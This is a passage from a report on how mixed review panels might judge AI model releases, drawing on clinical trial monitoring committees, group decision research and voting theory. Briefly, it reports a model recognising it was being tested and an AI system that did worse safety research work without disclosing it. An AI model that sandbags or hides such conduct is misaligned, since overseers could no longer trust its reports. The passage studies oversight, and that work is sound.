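The FDA recommended in 2006 that members know which treatment each group received. Side effects often reveal which drug a group is taking, so to hide this the statistician would have to label the groups one way for side effects and another way for benefits. Members then couldn't weigh benefits against side effects, which the FDA considers their most critical job. They also need to know the treatments because the standard of evidence is stricter for benefit than for harm. If more people are dying in Group B, which standard applies depends on what Group B received.

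A common compromise is to label the groups in the report by letter and send the key separately. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance still treats these results as unblinded, because they can be informative without the key.

A mixed body could borrow part of this idea by leaving the developer's name out of the first version of the evidence. Members would then judge the results before knowing whose model it was, which might help them treat companies alike. There are so few leading developers that members would often guess the name, but leaving it out takes little effort.

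### Reading too much into early results

Members may misread even a clear report. George, Freidlin and Korn (2004), in *Strength of accumulating evidence and data monitoring committee decision making*, surveyed 21 members of data monitoring committees on how they evaluate accumulating evidence, and concluded that some may read too much into developing trends. The mistake is easy to make, but a survey this small can't establish how common it is.

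Suppose ten patients have died, seven on the old drug and three on the new one. If the drugs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. With 70 deaths against 30, it would occur less than once in 10,000 trials. In both cases, 70% of the deaths were on the old drug, so members need the counts as well as the percentage.

### The same data in four displays

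The choice of graph can also affect a decision. Elting, Martin and colleagues (1999), in *Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions*, tested this on 34 physicians who conducted trials at a Texas cancer centre. Each physician looked at the results of four supposedly unrelated trials, one each in a table, a pie chart, a bar graph and an icon display, where each block represented a patient. For each trial, they had to decide whether to stop for an unplanned analysis or recruit more patients.

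All four displays used the same data. One treatment had worked for 88% of patients and the other for 62%, in groups of 50 and 60. Because the P value was 0.002, Elting and colleagues counted stopping as the correct decision, though the displays left the P value out. The physicians spent about 35 seconds on each display. None remarked that the data were similar, and six said, unprompted, that the data were too different to compare the displays meaningfully.

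| Display | Correct decisions | Physicians who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Icons | 82% | 0 |
| Table | 68% | 21 |
| Pie chart | 56% | 5 |
| Bar graph | 56% in the main text, 43% in the abstract | 8 |

The main text's figure for the bar graph is probably right, because 19 of 34 physicians is 56%, while no whole number out of 34 comes to 43%. The difference between icons and tables could be due to chance. Nobody preferred the icons, and eight physicians were openly contemptuous of them, so if a body lets its members choose the format, they may not choose the one that serves them best.

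The wording of the table mattered even more. Among physicians whose table listed failure rates, 93% made the correct decision, compared with 47% of those whose table listed success rates. The results were the same, since failure rates of 12% and 38% are equivalent to success rates of 88% and 62%. Elting and colleagues suggest loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, as an explanation. The gap may also have looked larger as failure rates, because 38 is more than three times 12, while 88 is less than one and a half times 62.

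These physicians each decided alone, in about half a minute, about hypothetical patients. A committee has more time, and one member may notice what another has missed. A more serious limitation is that stopping was always the right answer. A display that alarmed everyone into stopping would have scored 100%, so the experiment can't show whether icons and failure rates improve people's judgment or only make them more willing to stop. Given this uncertainty, showing a panel both success and failure rates is safer than showing failure rates alone.

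### What reviewers of AI systems receive

A clinical trial's data monitoring committee (DMC) sees results that the sponsor can't see, whereas bodies that review AI models usually see only what the developer passes on.

Review bodies inside AI companies mostly work from summaries. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, employees write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews both. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the board received management's decision, the capability report behind it and any feedback from staff or outsiders. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said outside reviewers would, in some circumstances, read its risk report with few or no redactions.

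Some outsiders can also use the model. In 2025 METR ran its own tests on OpenAI's GPT-5 before release and read some of its reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers. In some of that text, the model correctly identified that it was being tested, which its final answers might not have revealed. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model and its training, and METR largely had to trust the answers. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

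Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models and, in many cases, to let independent evaluators test them. The EU's Scientific Panel can also ask the European Commission to request information from a developer.

A lawyer or an ethicist can check different things depending on the access:

| Access | What a lawyer or ethicist can check | What they must take on trust |
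|---|---|---|
| Summary report | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence in the report, and whether the report covers the relevant duties and the people at risk | That the figures are correct and the developer left out nothing important |
| Individual test results and transcripts | Whether the counts match the records, what the testers called a failure, and which languages and users they covered | That the records are complete and the testers tried hard enough |
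| The model | How it responds to an ordinary user, and whether persistence or a change of language gets round a refusal | That it is the version the developer will release, and that it behaves the same way outside a test |
| Staff | Why the testers made their choices, which tests they abandoned and who objected | That employees know the answer and feel free to give it |

Moving from summaries to transcripts probably helps these members most. For example, a lawyer who read the transcripts of the hacking test could find the four tool crashes that the 15% success rate doesn't show. She would need an evaluator only to tell her how much the crashes matter.

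Having the ethicist use the model herself is more useful for finding a problem that nobody had thought to test than for showing that the model is safe. If she types in 20 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, it could still comply with about 14% of similar requests.

Staff can tell members things that no document covers. Members could ask, as Collins did about the gravitational-wave prototype, how the version that was tested differs from the one that will be used. They should ask the people who ran the tests, preferably without a manager in the room.

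The case for an independent analyst is stronger for AI than for medicine. Medical trials seldom change their design midway, but AI developers change their models and tests all the time, and the people making those changes normally know the latest scores. A mixed body should have its own analyst, who receives the complete records, takes no part in developing the model and can run extra analyses at members' request. The analyst should also find out which evidence an AI system produced and who checked it, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

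### A one-page evidence summary

The members also need a common starting point they can read in a few minutes. The page below is for a fictional model, and all its numbers are invented.

*Evidence summary (fictional model, invented numbers)*

Decision: whether the developer may release the model to the public.

Limit, agreed before testing: the whole 95% range for completed hacking tasks must lie below 30%.

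| Test | Count | Reassuring version | Worrying version | 95% range for the worrying version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, one attempt each | 6 of 40 completed | Failed 85% | Completed 15% | 7% to 29% |
| Same tasks, counting four tool crashes as completed | 10 of 40 completed | Failed 75% | Completed 25% | 14% to 40% |
| Previous model, 40 similar tasks | 3 of 40 completed | Failed 92.5% | Completed 7.5% | 3% to 20% |
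| Dangerous requests with the safety filter on | 15 of 300 got through | Blocked 95% | Let through 5% | 3% to 8% |
| Attempts to leave the test environment | 0 in 300 runs | Stayed inside in every run | No attempts seen | 0% to about 1% |

The developer ran the tests, and the panel's analyst counted the results from the records. An AI system graded the 300 filter tests, and a person rechecked 60 of them.

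The tests did not cover repeated attempts at the same task, attackers who bring their own tools, requests in languages other than English, or how long a small clinic could operate after an attack.

Taken on trust: that the developer supplied every run, and that it will release the same version of the model that it tested.

The first two rows show the ethicist how much the results depend on how tool crashes are counted, which the charter should already have settled. The third row helps prevent the mistake that worried George and colleagues. The new model completed twice as many tasks as its predecessor, but if the two were equally capable, luck alone would produce a gap that large almost half the time.

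The list of what nobody tested may be the part of the page where the lawyer, the ethicist and the clinic manager can add most. The developer should not write it alone, because its staff can't list a danger that never occurred to them. Each member could send the analyst one addition before the meeting.

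## How the members discuss and reach a verdict

A shared evidence summary gives the members of a mixed body the same starting point, but it also focuses their discussion on what they all know, so a fact that only one of them knows may never come up.

### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose an engineer, a lawyer and an ethicist have to decide whether a company may release a model. All three have read that the model completed 15% of its hacking tasks and that its safety filter blocked 95% of dangerous requests. Each also knows something the others don't.

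| Member | What only this member knows | Why it doesn't seem decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | With a free tool that anyone can download, the model completes about half the tasks | The filter would stop most attackers |
| Lawyer | The draft contract lets business customers switch the filter off | The model is bad at hacking anyway |
| Ethicist | Small clinics would have to turn patients away within hours of an attack | The model is weak and the filter works |

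Each member would vote for release, which is reasonable given what each knows. But their combined facts show that the model hacks well, has no filter for some customers, and endangers people who can't cope with an attack. If the members shared these facts, they would probably all vote to withhold the model. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a decision problem in which the best option becomes clear only if members pool facts that each holds alone.

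Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave a problem of this kind to students at Miami University, who worked in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. All three had four bad points each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two members read the same two. These groups could still have pieced together A's full record by talking.

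When every member had read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A, the right answer. When the good points were split among the members, only 18% of the 38 groups did, even though the experimenters had warned the students that others might have different information. Those seven groups all happened to include at least two members who already preferred A. Stasser and Titus had also expected groups to share more when their members arrived with conflicting preferences, but those groups did no better. This suggests that putting an engineer and an ethicist on the same panel may not be enough to make them share what they know.

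Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each member of a three-person body has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know has a 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, chance of coming up. A fact that only one member knows has a 40% chance, and if each member knows one such fact, the chance that all three come up is 0.4³, or about 6%. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so an engineer who favours release has little reason to bring up the free tool. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* points out that once somebody has mentioned a shared fact, others are more likely to repeat it. A fact that three people repeat can feel like three pieces of evidence.

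Later experiments confirmed the problem. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues combined 65 of them in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split up than when everyone had all of it. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups still chose the worse option even though the experimenters gave members the same goals and paid them for good decisions.

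Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing what everybody knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A chair could therefore help a lot by asking each member, before any debate, what they know that the summary leaves out.

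It may also help if the members know one another. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a murder mystery to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When the crucial clues were split among the members, groups with at least two acquaintances did best, because they pooled their information while strangers merely added up their opinions. This is a good reason for a body to meet before its first difficult case. However, some of Google's close-knit teams had shallow ethical discussions because members didn't want to disagree.

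### What the DAMOCLES project found

Experts on a data monitoring committee (DMC) have more at stake than students choosing an imaginary president, because their advice can end a clinical trial. The DAMOCLES project, which Britain's National Health Service commissioned, studied both DMCs and research on small groups in general. In *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials*, Grant, Altman and colleagues (2005) screened 3,194 references on small groups and kept 57 reviews, some of them about juries and political disasters. They also reviewed the literature on DMCs, checked 662 trial reports from 2000, of which 18% mentioned a DMC, and surveyed current trials and the policies of major organisations. Finally, they interviewed 14 experienced committee members and studied four trials that had faced difficult decisions.

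The resulting advice has a mixture of sources, and some of it has very little behind it:

| Advice | Evidence from general psychology | Evidence from real DMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the committee small | Reviews favour six to 12 members | Interviewees wanted six at most, and the typical committee had four |
| Choose an impartial chair who speaks last | Groups whose leader states a preference early consider fewer options | Interviewees called the chair pivotal |
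| Meet in person | Limited evidence that groups work more efficiently face to face | Nearly all interviewees preferred it, and one telephone meeting went badly |
| Avoid too much detail | Juries that hear more evidence convict more often, sometimes wrongly | Interviewees complained about vast reports |
| Rehearse hypothetical cases | None | A suggestion that perhaps nobody has tried |

In a group of three or four, one person can easily dominate and some points of view will be missing. With 12 or more, people may keep their opinions to themselves or fall into conflict. The DAMOCLES researchers eventually suggested that four or five members might suit many committees. This is closer to the interviewees' views than to the psychologists' range, which starts at six, and the researchers wanted more study of how size affects DMCs. Size may also matter less than it seems to, since juries of six and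 12 reach much the same verdicts, although the smaller ones recall less of the evidence.

Large groups also became more willing to take risks after a discussion in one analysis that Grant and colleagues describe, as did groups of experts and groups whose members didn't know each other well. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* covered 33 articles and also found an overall shift towards risk. The effect varies with the type of decision, so its size in an AI panel is unknown, but it's a reason for members to write down their own views before the discussion.

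Much of the research on leaders is about bosses, and Grant and colleagues admit that little is known about people who only run a meeting. The advice about the chair still seems sound. Juries usually choose a foreperson within minutes and tend to pick whoever sits at the head of the table or speaks first. That person then does 25–30% of the talking. In experiments with moral dilemmas, student groups reasoned less well when their leader scored poorly on a test of moral reasoning, and poor scorers were just as likely as good ones to take the lead. A mixed body should therefore not wait for a chair to emerge. It should also tell the chair what the job is, since none of the interviewees who had chaired a DMC had been told.

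One of the four case studies describes a poor meeting. A four-member data monitoring committee (DMC) held its first meeting by telephone because new evidence from outside the trial had raised doubts about whether to continue. The chair and one other member did most of the talking, though neither knew anything about the disease. The two specialists were less sure that the trial should go on, but found it hard to say so. After about half an hour, as one member remembered it, the chair concluded that the trial should continue with changes, and nobody objected. The committee that ran the trial stopped it anyway, and one DMC member was relieved. A video call might have gone better, since the chair could have seen who looked unhappy.

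Another committee had a problem that members of a mixed body will probably recognise. A new treatment for critically ill patients was saving lives, but nobody yet knew how many survivors would be severely disabled. The clinicians expected the statisticians to have the answer, but the statisticians said it was a clinical question, and so it "batted backwards and forwards". The members praised their chair for making them see that they had to decide how to weigh deaths against disabilities. One of them would still have liked to hear how somebody outside medicine weighed the two.

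A third committee came closer to being a mixed body. According to one member, its two joint chairs had experience in ethics and law and represented a common-sense view. Their colleagues thought the arrangement worked well. Yet the 14 experienced members whom Grant and colleagues interviewed separately were mostly hostile to ethicists, and one complained that ethicists "mix up everything". Perhaps a normative member wins respect more easily by running a good discussion than by arriving as the expert on right and wrong.

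The advice about detail rests on a rather stretched comparison with juries. More witnesses usually give a jury stronger evidence, but a longer report may not do the same for a committee. The members' own complaints are the better reason to keep reports short.

Before its first real case, an AI panel could rehearse by having each member write a verdict on whether to release a fictional model and then comparing the answers. If the lawyer would release it and the ethicist would not, they could find out why before a company had money at stake. This kind of rehearsal is untested, but it would take little effort. Members of one data monitoring committee (DMC) wished afterwards that they had discussed at the start how the trial might end, but they doubted that they would have foreseen what happened.

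Experiments give some support to the claims that overbearing leaders make group decisions worse and that methodical procedures make them better. Both claims are part of the theory of groupthink, which many people use to explain bad group decisions. Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a close-knit group wants to agree so much that it stops looking at alternatives. Janis based the idea on political disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Experiments have mostly failed to support the full theory, and closeness by itself seems to have little effect.

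### Three ways to structure a discussion

DMCs have traditionally used no formal method for reaching decisions apart from their stopping boundaries. Interviewees told Grant and colleagues that they doubted any would help, because every trial is different. But research on other groups has found that formal methods generally work at least as well as ordinary discussion and often better, though no single method has proved best.

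The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts influence one another without meeting. A coordinator sends each expert the same question, and they answer separately and give reasons. The coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and asks them to answer again. After two or three rounds, when the answers have mostly stopped changing, the coordinator reports the median and the range.

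Suppose five members estimate the chance that a model will contribute to a serious attack within a year. They answer 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 40%, so the median is 5%. The lawyer, who answered 40%, explains that customers can switch off the filter. In the second round they answer 10%, 15%, 20%, 20% and 35%, which raises the median to 20%. In a meeting, the lawyer might have kept quiet after hearing four low figures.

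Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the research in 1999 and found that Delphi groups generally did better than ordinary discussion groups, but not consistently better than groups that used other structured methods. The method's main weakness is that people may move towards the median just because it is the median. The coordinator should therefore ask anyone who changes an answer which reason persuaded them.

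In 2025 a team led by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, ran a Delphi study on AI and cyberattacks. The experts looked at a model's test scores and estimated how the model would affect factors such as the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they would do. The team also had language models play the part of experts. Splitting the risk into separate factors seems sensible, because a security specialist can say more about one step of an attack than about "risk" in general. But the final estimates will be hard to check, and several experts can agree on a number that is badly wrong.

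The nominal group technique, which dates from around 1970, brings people together but controls when they talk. The members first silently write down their reasons for and against a release. The chair then goes round the table, and each member reads out one item at a time until nobody has any left, while someone lists every item where everyone can see it. Nobody may argue until the list is complete, when the members discuss each item until they understand it. Finally, they rank or score the items privately, and the chair adds up the results.

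This is probably the best of the three methods for a hidden profile. The free tool and the contract would go on the list as long as the engineer and the lawyer wrote them down, even if nobody thought they were decisive. Research on brainstorming also gives some support for the silent start, since groups who call out ideas produce fewer and worse ones than people who work alone. The final ranking is less useful here because it shows which concerns matter most to the group, but not whether to release the model.

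In devil's advocacy, the group first drafts a verdict. The chair then asks one member to build the strongest case against it and gives that person time and access to the records. The advocate presents the case, the others answer it point by point, and the group keeps, changes or drops its draft.

Grant and colleagues report that appointing a devil's advocate works best when a decision is very uncertain but the group has enough information to argue about. On simple questions it can do harm, because a good advocate may talk the group out of a correct assumption. Groups with an advocate have made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but with more personal friction. An advocate can only use what they know, so the method does less to bring out facts that other members have not shared. The chair should give the job to a different member each time, or the others will start to discount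 what the usual advocate says.

A panel with one day to assess a release could combine all three. The week before, members would privately send the secretariat their estimates and reasons, and the secretariat would circulate only the reasons. The meeting would begin with each member in turn sharing any facts that only they know. An advocate would argue against the draft verdict after lunch, while there was still time to change it.

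### When a majority is likely to be right

However good the discussion, the members may still disagree at the end, and somebody has to turn several opinions into one verdict. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed why a vote can be more accurate than the people who cast it. Suppose five members have to judge whether a model could break into a typical clinic's network. Each has a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

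| Members who are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² | 30.9% |
| Four | 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 | 36.0% |
| Five | 0.7⁵ | 16.8% |
| At least three | | 83.7% |

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four members are right, respectively. A majority of five is therefore right about 84% of the time, and a majority of nine about 90%. With enough members, the majority would almost never be wrong. But if each of five members were right only 40% of the time, the majority would do worse than a single member, being right about 32% of the time.

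The weak point is the assumption that members judge independently, because members who read the same report tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the developer's report is sound 80% of the time and misleading 20% of the time. Each member is right 80% of the time with a sound report but only 30% of the time with a misleading one, which still averages 70%. A majority of five is then right about 94% of the time with a sound report and 16% with a misleading one, or about 79% overall. Even a thousand members would be right only about 80% of the time, since most of them would be wrong whenever the report was misleading. Beyond a certain point, a second source of evidence improves the verdict more than extra members do.

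Members also differ in how much they know. Suppose the evaluator is right 90% of the time on questions about hacking and the other four members are right 60% of the time. A majority vote will be right about 79% of the time, so the body would do better to leave these questions to the evaluator.

A body could weight the votes. If members' mistakes are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate weight for a member who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). This gives the evaluator a weight of 2.20 and each of the other four members 0.41, so the evaluator would outvote them combined. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. Groups could use each member's confidence instead, but confident people are often wrong.

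Weighting votes by confidence also cannot make up for facts that members haven't shared. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different fact in the suspect's favour. Each leans towards guilty by two facts to one, so a weighted vote gives a guilty verdict. If they shared what they knew, they would have three facts in the suspect's favour and two against.

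Condorcet's result applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether a model can break into a clinic's network. The question of whether it's fair to expose the clinic's patients to that risk may not have one, and a 4–1 vote on fairness doesn't make the four more likely to be correct in any way that someone could check.

### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

A stranger problem can occur even if all the members think clearly. Suppose a charter requires the body to halt a release if two things are true: the model can carry out serious attacks, and its safeguards would not stop them. The three members vote as follows:

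| | Can the model carry out serious attacks? | Would the safeguards fail? | Halt the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Ethicist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The body as a whole has misapplied the charter, even though every member applied it correctly. It has concluded, each time by two votes to one, that the model is dangerous, that the safeguards would fail, and that the release may go ahead. That record would be very useful in court to lawyers for a company or a patient.

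The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later called the general problem the discursive dilemma. Pettit and Christian List proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent group opinions if it treats all members alike, treats all questions alike and allows members to hold any consistent set of opinions.

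The body must therefore either vote on the premises and let the charter determine the verdict, which here means halting the release, or vote only on the conclusion, which means allowing it.

Whether the members vote on the premises or on the conclusion affects which mistakes the body makes. Suppose the model is dangerous and the safeguards would fail, so the body should halt the release. Suppose also that each of the three members is right about each premise 70% of the time, and that all their mistakes are independent. If they vote on the premises, a majority gets each one right 78.4% of the time, so the body halts the release 0.784², or about 61%, of the time. If they vote on the conclusion, each member favours a halt only if they believe both premises, which happens 0.7², or 49%, of the time. A majority then favours a halt about 49% of the time too.

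Voting on premises therefore blocks more unsafe releases, but also more safe ones. If the model is dangerous but its safeguards would work, voting on premises wrongly halts the release about 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the conclusion. A body that thinks a wrongful release is much worse than a wrongful refusal should prefer voting on premises when the charter has this form.

Real people may not behave as the calculation suggests. Grant and colleagues describe a mock-jury study in which a defendant was liable only if two conditions were both met. Juries that began by voting on the verdict were more likely to find the defendant liable than juries that began with the evidence, although the calculation suggests the opposite. Perhaps the jurors who started with the verdict never checked the two conditions separately.

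Voting on premises also gives outsiders reasons that lead to the verdict. But most members may have to sign a verdict they reject, and members who foresee this may vote against their real opinions to avoid it. A lawyer who thinks the model is dangerous but wants the release to go ahead could vote that it isn't dangerous, and so prevent the halt. The choice of premises can also decide the result, so the charter should set them before anyone knows which model they will apply to.

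A workable rule would be for the members to vote first on the premises and then on the conclusion. If the two results conflict, the members should discuss the case once more, since the conflict may come from a fact that one of them hasn't shared. If the conflict remains, the vote on the premises should determine the verdict, and the members should record both votes.

### Consensus, votes and dissent

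DMCs rarely vote. Their chairs usually lead an open discussion until they can state a conclusion that everyone accepts, and only one of the 14 interviewees could remember a committee voting. One interviewee argued that if a committee is unsure whether to stop a trial, the rest of the world will be unsure too, so the members should carry on until they all agree.

This argument works for a trial because the trial continues if the members can't agree. Requiring unanimity always favours the default. A single member can block an AI company's release if the company needs every member's approval, but can let it through if the body must be unanimous to stop it.

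Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a simple majority makes a large difference. Suppose each of five members is right 70% of the time about whether a model is safe, and each votes independently. If a release requires all five votes, a dangerous model is released about 0.2% of the time and a safe one 17% of the time. With a simple majority, the figures are about 16% and 84%. Discussion would bring the votes closer together, so the real figures would be less extreme, but requiring unanimity could still delay a release for a long time.

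Juries offer some evidence on how the voting rule affects discussion. Juries that must be unanimous deliberate longer, spend more time on what the law means and more often fail to reach a verdict. Those that need only a majority tend to stop talking once they have one. Both kinds of jury usually reach the same verdicts. In about 90% of cases, the jury reaches the verdict that most jurors favoured before deliberating, so deliberation may change fewer minds than people expect.

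An early show of hands shows everyone which side is winning, and after that the pressure to conform influences members more than the arguments do. Grant and colleagues conclude that secret votes are useful early on, when members haven't yet heard all the arguments, and public votes are useful later, when members should be ready to defend their views or change them. They recommend voting only after a full discussion.

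Members of a committee can believe they all agreed when one of them did not. In the remaining DAMOCLES case study, a committee recommended stopping a trial in which too many patients on a new drug were dying. The chair called the decision "clear-cut", and another member called it unanimous, though some had felt more strongly than others. But one clinician told the interviewer, "I thought I was a single dissenter". The clinician believed that the dose was the problem, wanted to change the trial rather than end it, and thought that nobody else on the committee understood the drug. None of the other members interviewed remembered any disagreement.

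The committee may well have been right to stop, given the deaths. But readers of its unanimous recommendation could not have known that one of its clinicians thought a different dose might work, which would have been useful to anyone planning another trial.

A 4–1 vote doesn't show whether the dissenter had a mild doubt or expected people to die. It also makes the minority look weaker than its reasons may be. Research on groups suggests that a minority can persuade others if its members stay consistent, but that it has less influence if they also differ visibly from the majority, such as in gender, religion or skin colour. An ethicist or a clinic manager who disagrees with three technical colleagues may have a similar disadvantage, and counting votes doesn't correct it.

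Whichever method a body uses, it should therefore record disagreement separately from the verdict. The interviewees agreed that DMC minutes should not attach names to opinions, and one opposed keeping any minutes of closed sessions because they could expose the members. Anonymity makes it easier to speak freely. But on a five-member body with one lawyer and one ethicist, readers will often guess who wrote what, so dissenters should be able to choose whether to sign.

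Before anyone leaves, the chair can read the draft verdict aloud and ask each member to write down whether they accept it, how sure they are, which premise they doubt and what evidence would change their mind. The chair then reads the answers aloud without names. The clinician who wanted a different dose would have had to write that down, and the other members would have had to answer the objection or send it on with their recommendation.

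## Independence, power and what happens to the verdict

Once a body has agreed on a verdict and recorded any dissent, somebody else usually decides what to do about the verdict. A data monitoring committee (DMC) normally only advises, so a sponsor can continue a clinical trial after its committee recommends stopping.

### Why trial committees advise

This arrangement can be justified even though the members are often the only people who have seen the results by treatment group. The sponsor has to answer to regulators, courts and patients for what happens in the trial. It may also know things the committee doesn't, such as the results of an unpublished trial of the same drug.

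After the closed session, the chair normally writes to the sponsor. In most cases the chair recommends only that the trial continue as planned, which doesn't reveal which treatment is ahead. A recommendation to stop is harder to deliver because the sponsor can't sensibly decide without knowing the reason, so the chair usually shows the results to a few senior people who don't run the trial from day to day. If they decide to continue, the doctors treating the patients still won't know which treatment looks better.

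A committee that disagrees with the sponsor's decision can ask for a meeting, put its objection in writing, urge the sponsor to inform the regulator, or resign, but it can't give the sponsor orders. The sponsor's side can also be more cautious than the committee. In one of the DAMOCLES case studies, the committee wanted the trial to continue with changes, but the people running the trial stopped it.

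Sponsors still have good reason to listen to a DMC. A company needs a regulator's approval to sell a drug, and the regulator can ask what the committee recommended and why the company didn't follow it. Hospitals and ethics committees can also withdraw from a trial they no longer trust. Few AI companies need anyone's approval before they release a model, and a mixed body that gave advice without this kind of binding power behind it would be much weaker than a DMC.

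### The AstraZeneca dispute

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic disease in a trial of more than 32,000 people, most of them in the United States. The figure came from 141 cases recorded up to 17 February, but the trial's DMC had seen later cases. That night it wrote to the company and to two US government agencies supporting the trial.

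In the letter, which The Washington Post obtained, the members objected that AstraZeneca had published the most favourable data when more recent and complete data were available. They put the vaccine's effectiveness at between 69% and 74%. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the dispute public shortly after midnight, announcing that the committee was concerned that the company might have used outdated information.

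AstraZeneca replied that it had set the cut-off date for the interim analysis in advance, and promised newer figures within 48 hours. On 25 March it reported 76% effectiveness, based on 190 cases. The journal article published in September gave 74%.

The later cases implied a noticeably lower effectiveness than the change from 79% to 76% suggests. Two volunteers received the vaccine for each one who received a placebo. At 79% effectiveness, the first 141 cases would include about 42 vaccinated volunteers and 99 on placebo, and at 76%, all 190 cases would include about 62 and 128. About 20 of the 49 new cases were therefore among the vaccinated and 29 on placebo, which gives an effectiveness of 1 − (20/2)/29, or about 66%, for the new cases alone. An estimate from 49 cases is rough, but it gave the members some reason to think that the headline figure was already out of date.

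The company's defence has some merit, because fixing a cut-off date in advance prevents a sponsor from choosing a flattering one later. But a rule about when to analyse the data doesn't require anyone to announce the result after newer cases have come in.

The committee had no power over the press release. Its objection had an effect because it went to a public agency as well as to the company, and the agency was willing to publish it. If AstraZeneca had been the only recipient, the public might not have heard of the disagreement for months. But a midnight rebuke in the middle of a pandemic may also have put people off a vaccine that worked. A charter could reduce that risk by letting the body read any public statement about its findings before the company issues it, and correct the statement if the company won't. An AI company will probably want to announce that an independent panel has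 approved its model, so a mixed body needs these rights at least as much as a DMC does.

### The EU's Scientific Panel

Under European Union law, warnings from one group of AI experts can lead to a regulator's order. This group, the Scientific Panel, advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel's 60 members began two-year terms on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

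The Commission had needed the panel earlier. The AI Office would not have its full powers until August 2026, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for the year before that. The panel did not exist for the first ten months of that year.

The panel is mixed, but technical members seem to dominate it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's rules, calls for expertise in fundamental rights and equality "as appropriate". The European Commission lists mostly technical fields for the chosen experts, such as capability evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counts ten of its people among the 60 experts. The normative members include the legal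 scholars Céline Castets-Renard and Michèle Finck and the philosopher Judith Simon.

Nationality also affected who got a seat. The Commission had to appoint at least one person from each member state if a qualified candidate applied, and no more than three from any one state. At least 48 of the 60 members, or four-fifths, had to be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, blamed the member states for these quotas and doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced models. Zenner wanted people who had tested such models from outside the companies that made them.

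### Independence from companies and from the regulator

Members of the Scientific Panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interests, including those of close relatives, that might reasonably seem to compromise them, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

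An earlier, stricter draft barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). The ICCL wanted any declared conflict to disqualify a candidate. Under the final text, someone who owns shares in an AI company has to declare them but does not automatically lose the seat. There is also no waiting period. The European Commission (2025) required candidates to be free of such jobs and contracts when they applied, so a researcher could leave a company one month and apply the next. This matters because people who leave AI companies often keep their shares.

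The ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that nobody can "actively manage" conflicts of interest in a field where AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and academics. It also warns that a company could overturn a decision in court by showing that the panel was not impartial, as had recently happened in a case about medicines. Zenner replies, in effect, that the best people in the field often have research grants or testing contracts from industry, and that this is tolerable if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

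Zenner's argument works better for the panel's votes than for its detailed work. One member with a grant from OpenAI makes little difference among 60 voters. But the Commission can give each task to just three people, a rapporteur and two contributors, and a single conflict among them could shape the whole analysis. The strictest test should therefore apply to those three. Under the regulation, the Commission must consider conflicts when it assigns tasks. ICCL objected to this clause in the draft because it implies that some members will have conflicts. Some probably will, which is a good reason to keep the clause.

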